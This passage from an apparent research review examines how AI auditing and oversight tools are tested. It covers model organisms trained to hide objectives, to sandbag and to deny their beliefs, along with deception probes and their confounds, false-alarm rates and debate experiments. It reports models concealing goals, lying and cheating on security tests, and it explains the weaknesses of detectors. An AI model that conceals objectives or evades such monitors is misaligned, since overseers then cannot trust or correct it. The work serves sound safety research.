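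A second way to plant an answer is to train a network until it has a chosen mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers trained to follow compiled programs, and one trained to follow a simplified version of the circuit proposed for the mango task. The training adjusts the weights until interchange interventions give the results the program predicts. The resulting weights are less artificial than compiled ones. But Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible accounts of a network can pass such intervention tests.

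The third way is to train a working language model further until it has a planted behaviour. Researchers call the result a model organism. This allows tests on large models, but the testers don't know how the model produces the behaviour. Such a test can therefore show that a tool helps people find hidden behaviours, but not that the tool has found the right mechanism.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

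The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, these graders gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the graders. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

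Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, so they could use SAEs, question the model and search the data. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams in the game as identifying the objective by inspecting SAE features. The game's design doesn't justify giving SAEs that much credit. The training data included the documents about the graders, so a team could have found the answer by reading them. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the restricted one.

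To measure what SAEs add, organisers would need to compare teams given only the weights, only the data, both, or neither, with several teams in each group. That would take many people, since nobody can investigate the same model blind twice.

### The 56 models of AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons practical by using an AI investigator instead of people. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour with conversations that demonstrate it and, in separate copies, with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models readily confessed, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder training used only examples of good concealment,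 while the stronger training also penalised confessions. Two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training give four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
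|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. The helper is another language model that writes varied prompts. None of the three best tools uses the model's internals.

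The researchers also tested five interpretability tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which translates activations from an intermediate layer directly into words. On models where the answer was planted with documents and the concealment training was milder, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four points. In the hardest group, where the answer was planted with conversations and the concealment training was stronger, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than only talking to the model, and the best did only 2.1 points better. Each rate in this group comes from 224 runs, so a 2.1-point lead could easily be luck.

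A tool can score low even if it provides useful information. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. When it used SAEs on a model that cheats on programming tests, it saw features about the input and output formats of programming problems but usually failed to draw the right conclusion. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

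A tool's implementation also affects how well it works. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering that uses a different intervention and different examples for finding the honesty direction. On the document-trained models, it succeeded in about 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version and 42% to 44% without steering. The original result was therefore much stronger evidence against that implementation than against the idea of honesty steering.

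### When asking is enough

An investigator can succeed with an interpretability tool even when everything useful came from talking to the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and expose it by controlling what models say about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other attributes, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

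An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. Let Y be the model's decision in a new case X, D the ten decisions it has seen, V the model's explanation and W the output of a tool. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the added information defined earlier, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. But a gain of five percentage points needs only 0.005 nats, so even a tool that adds very little information could be useful in principle.

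Asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any interpretability tool when its explanations were correct. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each attribute influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. A useless tool can therefore look good in an audit where models explain themselves truthfully, unless a second investigator gets the same conversation without the tool.

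### Traces of the planting

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in ways that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the models from which they were made. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations for each of the first five words or word pieces:

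δ = average of (h after planting − h before planting)

The difference often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers used this difference to steer a model trained to express a love of cats, and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about coffee and cats. An investigator that could use the differences identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of the models. The best investigator without them identified it in 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

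The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve by always slightly favouring baking. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their planting data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A tool that detects the trace might therefore fail on a behaviour learned during ordinary training.

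Tools that only use text can also benefit from traces of training. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on the other models. The document-trained models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text may make them reproduce content from those documents. Similarly, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers revealed this behaviour by writing messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. It had presumably seen such users in its training conversations.

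Testers can look for traces by applying a tool to texts unrelated to the behaviour, as Minder and colleagues did, and by planting the same behaviour in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour was about equally strong in all versions. The success of activation oracles and other tools still varied widely with the training method. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one behaviour they checked, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain these differences.

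The two teams disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data, and in their experiments even one part unrelated text in eleven greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, this made the behaviour harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

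One reason may be that mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in Minder and colleagues' models, most of all in a small Llama model, so their tools had less to find. Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength constant. But their results with the logit lens were closer to Minder and colleagues' conclusion, so the choice of tool may also matter. For now, mixing in unrelated data does not guarantee a realistic test.

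When Szablewski and colleagues trained a fresh model on the answers of a model with a planted behaviour, activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models planted directly. The models had only about a billion weights each, so we don't yet know whether this holds for large ones.

### Damage from the planting

Planting an answer in a model can make a test too hard as well as too easy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that both stated false baking facts 71% of the time. One had deteriorated so much that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens found fewer relevant words in it. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

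The logit lens may have failed on Pando partly because the models were damaged in a way that a model in public use wouldn't be. Wang and colleagues found that the original Pando models had lost much of their ability to converse. They retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most ability. Pando's negative results may therefore be weaker evidence for Zhong and colleagues' argument that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed at real audits.

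The check is to compare each planted model with the original on general knowledge, conversation and written reasoning before any audit begins. Sheshadri and colleagues did some of this, and found that three retrained models kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues also suggest a repair, which is to average the weights of the planted model, W₁, with those of the original, W₀:

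W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Lowering q from 1 undoes some of the damage, but lowering it too far also removes the behaviour.

### Guessing from a list and tuning on the test

In the invented example of ten models, the tool chose from a list of 14 behaviours. AuditBench also has 14 behaviours, and its investigator makes ten predictions. Someone who knew the list and named ten behaviours at random would succeed 71% of the time without examining the model, which is better than the best tool in the table. The investigator had to come up with its own predictions, so it was presumably much less likely to succeed by luck. But the list is now public, and future investigators may have read it in training. Even without the list, an investigator can use some of its ten guesses on common faults such as flattery.

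Testers can measure how often a tool scores by accident by grading its predictions about one model against the behaviours planted in others. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar, grading each tool's output for one behaviour as if it were about another. Activation oracles almost never scored by accident, but many logit lens results were no better than these accidental scores.

Tuning a tool on the models later used to test it is a more familiar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings such as steering strength and the filter for SAE features using 12 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. All 12 had the milder concealment training. The published success rates seem to include these models. The paper's main example of an SAE helping also uses one of them, a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation. The investigator discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 runs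 without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them.

Interpretability tools also helped most in one of the two groups that contain models used for tuning. That may be because the group is easier to audit, but the tuning could have contributed. The researchers could check by separately reporting the results for the other eight behaviours, whose models were not used for tuning.

### Models with nothing planted

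All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often investigators raise false alarms about innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two did badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

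After 160 hours of work, the investigating team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. Without innocent models in the game, the team would have scored one out of two, and nobody would have known that it accused every model that looked odd.

In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out planted behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. It does not yet compare this technique with other auditing methods.

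Testing a tool on three innocent models can reveal a very high false-alarm rate but can't establish a low one. A tool with a false-alarm rate of p raises no alarms on n innocent models with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tool that wrongly flags half of all innocent models would still pass a test on three of them one time in eight. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires testing 59 innocent models without a false alarm.

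The innocent models should also go through similar training to the planted ones, but with harmless data. Otherwise a tool could tell the two groups apart just by detecting the extra training. A model with nothing planted may still have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their investigator may have found real problems that Llama already had, which their scoring counts as wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore check each apparent false alarm with further experiments before counting it against the tool.

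### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers disagree about how much these tests reveal about behaviours that nobody planted. Minder and colleagues think the traces in narrowly trained models are artificially strong, although they expect better-made models to be useful. Szablewski and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from any single model. Sheshadri and colleagues in effect reply that tools should be tested on behaviours planted in many ways, since nobody knows which way comes closest to the real problem. Taylor and colleagues note that their planted sandbaggers could be easier to deal with than natural ones, because training removes the habit so readily. They could also be harder, because a model that underperforms without being trained to might write out its reasons.

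Success with one way of planting seems to me weak evidence about natural behaviours.

In AuditBench, interpretability tools that helped with one kind of planted model made results worse with others, so there is little reason to expect them to help with models that have nothing planted. Success across many kinds is better evidence, because different ways of planting probably leave different traces, and a tool that detects only one trace would then not succeed on all of them. Failure is also informative, but only after testers have ruled out a damaged model, a badly built tool and an investigator who ignored the tool's output.

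Accidental faults partly avoid this problem. While checking 11,060 AuditBench transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models finished their replies by inventing the user's next message. They traced this to the data for the stronger concealment training, where about 11% of the examples mistakenly taught models to write a user's message instead of a reply. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but its cause is now about as certain as that of any planted one. The odd Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6 also came from faulty data.

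Testers could collect such faults and give the uncorrected models to investigators who don't know what went wrong. The collection would still be biased towards faults that are easy to notice, because it could only include faults that somebody had already found.

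## Testing deception detectors when the labels are uncertain

A deception detector should flag when a model is trying to mislead people, and it would be most useful for a model capable enough to leave no other evidence. Testers score a detector by running it on answers they have labelled deceptive or honest and counting how often it agrees with the labels. But they often don't know which answers are actually deceptive, whereas researchers who plant a behaviour in a model, or trace a fault back to bad data, know what an investigator should find. If the labels are wrong, a high score may only mean that the detector makes the same mistakes.

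Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples this test needs. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example therefore requires judging the model's beliefs and goals, as well as whether its answer is true.

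### What a false answer leaves open

A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one, so testers usually ask the question in a neutral setting first. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes this method in part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from open language models. A model answers multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security, then gets them again in a harmful setting, such as a request for help with a weapon. If its new answer contradicts the belief it showed before, the reply counts as deceptive.

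This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have acted on a reflex. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is more likely to be trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which may have been a plan to fool the monitor but could equally have been a habit that training reinforced. Testers can try to distinguish the two by changing the model's incentives, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists as a way to measure strategic deception.

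A model that says something false may also be playing a part, in which case it isn't being deceptive. In MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also narrated the agent's posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use, and the models rated most of them much less plausible than prompts from real developers. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have drawn attention to the prompts' artificiality.

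A model sometimes gives a wrong answer as an awkward way of following instructions rather than to deceive. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user says that the right answer to a virology question will help make a weapon and asks for only the letter of the answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. It may still have been trying to deceive and failed to leave out the explanation. Anthropic has tested lie detection in a similar setting with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Labeling such answers as lies could be right for Claude even if it is wrong for Gemma, so testers have to check each model separately.

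A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Telling it to stop roleplaying did not restore its usual identity. The same instruction did work when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", and it almost always worked after MASK prompts. Gemini seems to have believed the claim, in which case it was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen.

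These doubts are hard to remove because inferring beliefs from actions requires some idea of what the actor wants. An animal's wants are easy to guess, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it can only produce more text. If it contradicts itself between two settings, there may be no evidence of which statement, if either, it believes.

### Ways round the problem

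Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and judge them useful but insufficient. One is to detect statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the labels still depend on what the model believes, and testers still have to decide whether a false statement made while playing a role counts. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, so a detector of known falsehoods would miss some deception.

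Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, its response can clearly be labeled deceptive. But testers can't use these labels to identify a detector that merely spots talk of lying, like the one mentioned earlier, and deception that the model doesn't write about is mislabeled as honest. Current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan, but later models may be able to.

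Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and deny it. They then have to check that the model acquired the belief, but because it was trained to deny it, they can't just ask. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They trained 13 new models that reason in writing, and kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. For example, one model was trained to believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. In indirect tests like this, models of this type acted on the trained gender 60% of the time in one version and 78% in another. These results are better than those of earlier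 models, but they don't establish what a model believed in any particular conversation. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is circular, because proving that a model is lying already requires a way of detecting its lies. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

Agents that use software leave better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models took banned shortcuts in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of the denials may have been lies, but a model might also not have considered the shortcut cheating. Realistic settings tend to add alternative explanations that testers have to rule out.

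Finally, detectors developed on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody could show it without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want good evidence before halting a release because of an alarm.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for single statements. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector helps. But it might help by recognising the situations in which players usually lie, so it would have to help in other games as well to show that it detects lying itself.

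The argument is convincing against claims to detect strategic deception. It is weaker against the more modest hope, which Cooney and colleagues describe, that a detector could be one of several tools for finding trouble. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still be useful for this, and testers can label harmful actions without deciding what the model intended.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

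The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then supplied the start of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the", which was the same in both cases. They left out the last few words, which would show whether the statement was true. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

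Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on very different material. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading bot can trade on an inside tip, against company policy, and then lie to its boss about it. Another scenario involved sandbagging. On tests such as these, the AUROC was above 0.96, and they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of single-word scores exceeded it, when it should have used the average score for each answer. After they corrected this, the catch rate was 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

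It is impressive that such a simple probe generalizes from facts about whales to insider trading. But the training pairs differ only in the instruction, so the probe may detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a game where a model must tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same. As with the translation neuron, testers need the cases where the two differ, here those with rivals, to tell which one a probe has learned.

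Natarajan and colleagues applied the original method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten test sets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.984. The highest score came from a game in which the model is explicitly told to convince the user of something, such as that it is human. The lowest came from a part of MASK, where the pressure to lie often comes from an assigned role. A probe that detects instructions to deceive would produce this pattern, but the test sets also differ in other ways. The probe also flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model cast as a company spokesperson.

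The researchers conclude that deception probes detect the intent to deceive. When they varied the instructions and facts used, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. But performance would also depend heavily on the choice of instructions if the probes detected the instructions themselves rather than the intent to deceive, so this result doesn't show which one they detect.

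In some tests, the label also depends on whether the model was told to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right, though it withholds those instructions from its probes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had a perfect AUROC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. To rule out prompt length as an explanation, it pads the honest prompts until they are as long as the ones that produce lies. The prompts still differ in what they ask for, and because that difference remains after translation, the probe could be detecting it instead of the lie.

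### The wording of a lie

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found an especially simple confound in the part of Liars' Bench where models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

To control for wording, the researchers compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They built their main detectors from the difference between the model's activations in deceptive and honest roles. On Llama's identical replies, these detectors scored within the range of scores from random directions. The researchers found another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. This direction separated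 lies from identically worded honest replies on two of the four models they tested, and narrowly on a third. The topic could still have affected these results, because the lies and the honest replies were answers to different questions.

Writing style can also mislead probes, but Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that training on varied styles raised the AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. Varied training data can therefore remove a confound once researchers have identified it.

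A monitor that reads only the text can use many of these clues too. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack and colleagues therefore compared such a monitor with one that also used a probe, to measure what the probe added. According to Natarajan and colleagues, this work also confirmed that the probes pick up spurious correlations and often flag fiction and role-play. The comparison still depends on the labels. If role-play is labelled as deception, a probe that detects role-play will seem to add something whenever the text monitor misses the role-play.

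### Results on new kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the 13 models they had trained. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.85 when prompts made the models lie, but only 0.52 on lies the models had been trained to tell, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Training may not be the main cause of the drop, because the probe also did badly when a prompt made the model hide the user's gender.

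A new probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured the judge because the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the conversations.

Hopkins and colleagues trained whole models to say whether they had lied. The models' AUROC was about 0.95 for types of lie in the training data and 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. Training on one kind of denied ability helped the models detect another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A possible reason is that a model has no access to what caused its own answer. Hopkins and colleagues also consider that some labels may be wrong. For example, if a role had changed what the model believed, the detector would have learned to spot the change of context instead of lies.

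### What wrong labels do to a score

Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their first labels, and about a quarter of them changed. Let a be the share of answers labelled deceptive that are really honest, and b the share labelled honest that are really deceptive. If the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical of what they really are, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

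If 25% of the answers labelled deceptive are actually honest, and all the answers labelled honest are correctly labelled, a perfect detector scores only 0.875. With the same labels, a detector that catches 95% of deceptive answers and has a 1% false alarm rate will seem to catch only about 71.5%.

Deceptive answers mislabelled as honest inflate a detector's measured false-alarm rate. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK in which a model speaks for a church with a rodent problem. The model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, so MASK labelled it honest, but it also made up the detail that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. If a detector flagged the answer because of that detail, the flag would be scored as a false alarm. If 5% of the answers labelled honest were deceptive, a detector that caught 95% of deceptive answers and had a true false-alarm rate of 1% would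 appear to have a rate of 5.7%.

Systematic labelling mistakes can do more damage than random ones, because they can make a worse detector score higher. Suppose that of 100 answers labelled deceptive, 60 are only role-play and 40 are only deception, while 100 answers labelled honest contain neither. A probe that detects only role-play gets an AUROC of 0.80, while a perfect deception detector gets 0.70. Collecting more answers with the same labelling rule would only make testers more confident in the wrong detector.

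Asking a language model to correct the labels helps only if the model labels more accurately than the original rule. It also makes comparisons harder because, as Smith and colleagues note, a judge whose verdicts define the right answers will always score 100%. Models similar to the judge may also have an advantage. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, with simple prompts and no extra training, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. That may be real skill, but some of it could come from Qwen and the labelling model having similar ideas of what counts as a lie.

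### How many alarms would be right

Even with perfect labels, a test score doesn't show how far to trust an alarm, because tests usually contain far more deception than ordinary use. Let s be the share of deceptive answers that a detector catches, f the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, and π the share of all answers that are deceptive. The share of alarms that are right is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

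Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, or about 9%, are deceptive.

| Deceptive answers | Right alarms per 100,000 answers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
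|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 1% |

Such a detector might still be worth running, because an alarm raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to about 9%. That could justify a closer look, but not a conclusion that the model is deceptive. Existing detectors are weaker. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of each test set's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Even at 47%, if 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct.

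A second detector would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. If two detectors each caught 95% of deceptive answers and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones, and both flagged an answer, the probability of deception would be about 90%. But two probes that both mistake fiction for deception will raise the same false alarms. The false alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on answers to ordinary instructions, and a service where people write a lot of fiction could produce many more false alarms.

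When 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of deceptive answers can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 honest ones if at least half of its alarms are to be right. Testers would need about 3,000 honest answers without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one of those answers were deceptive but mislabeled as honest, a perfect detector would flag it and fail the test.

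## Testing debate, weak supervision and reasoning monitors

Testers of deception detectors are often unsure which answers are deceptive. Oversight methods are hard to test for a related reason, which is that people want them for questions they can't answer themselves. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate performance on such tasks. They therefore can't easily check whether an oversight method has led them to the right answer. Researchers have to test the method on questions that somebody can answer, then argue that it will also work on questions that nobody can.

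*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In the experiment, people worked on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers, which the participants lacked.

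### A judge who hasn't read the story

Most debate experiments create this gap by withholding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge is little help with an invented story, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

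The debaters could close the gap by quoting the whole story. To discourage this, each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. The average debate between people revealed only 3.5% of the story.

This design assumes that a lack of information is a good substitute for a lack of ability. But someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a sentence from it, whereas someone supervising a much better mathematician may not understand the decisive step of a proof even after seeing it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories and acknowledge that their debaters were stronger only because they had the text. They also expect the method to depend on verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

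The choice of questions also makes the test easier. Both teams used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This gives them reliable labels but leaves out questions on which well-informed people disagree, and overseers will probably face many of those.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a gap in ability between judge and debaters. In some of its tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge is a weaker model than the debaters but has the same information. The gap is still modest, and the experimenters still know the answers.

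### What to compare a debate with

Suppose judges answer 80% of questions correctly after reading debates. Whether that is a good result depends on how well they would have done without the debates, which researchers estimate using several comparisons.

- The judge alone answers without any help. This shows how much the debate adds.
- The judge with full access reads the story. This gives a rough upper limit.
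- In consultancy, the judge talks to one adviser, whom the experimenters have assigned to argue for one of the answers. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training will reward whatever sounds convincing.

If judges are more accurate with debate than alone, the debate has conveyed something useful, but that may be the quotes rather than the arguments. If they are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, having an opponent helps. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because experimenters assign consultants the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who believed every consultant would be wrong just as often. If debate judges are less accurate than judges with full access, that doesn't count against debate when nobody can have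 full access in practice, but the size of the gap shows how much information the debate failed to convey.

### How the verdict changed from 2022 to 2024

An early experiment compared showing people excerpts with and without arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a long passage, too little time to read it properly. Some saw only the passage, some also saw excerpts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the passage, the excerpts and the writers' arguments. People did worst with only the passage and best with the excerpts but no arguments.

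Without the excerpts-only condition, the arguments would have seemed to help. The result is weaker evidence against debate in general, because the writers worked independently and never answered each other. Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need several turns.

Later experiments added rebuttals and found larger effects. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

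| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | – |

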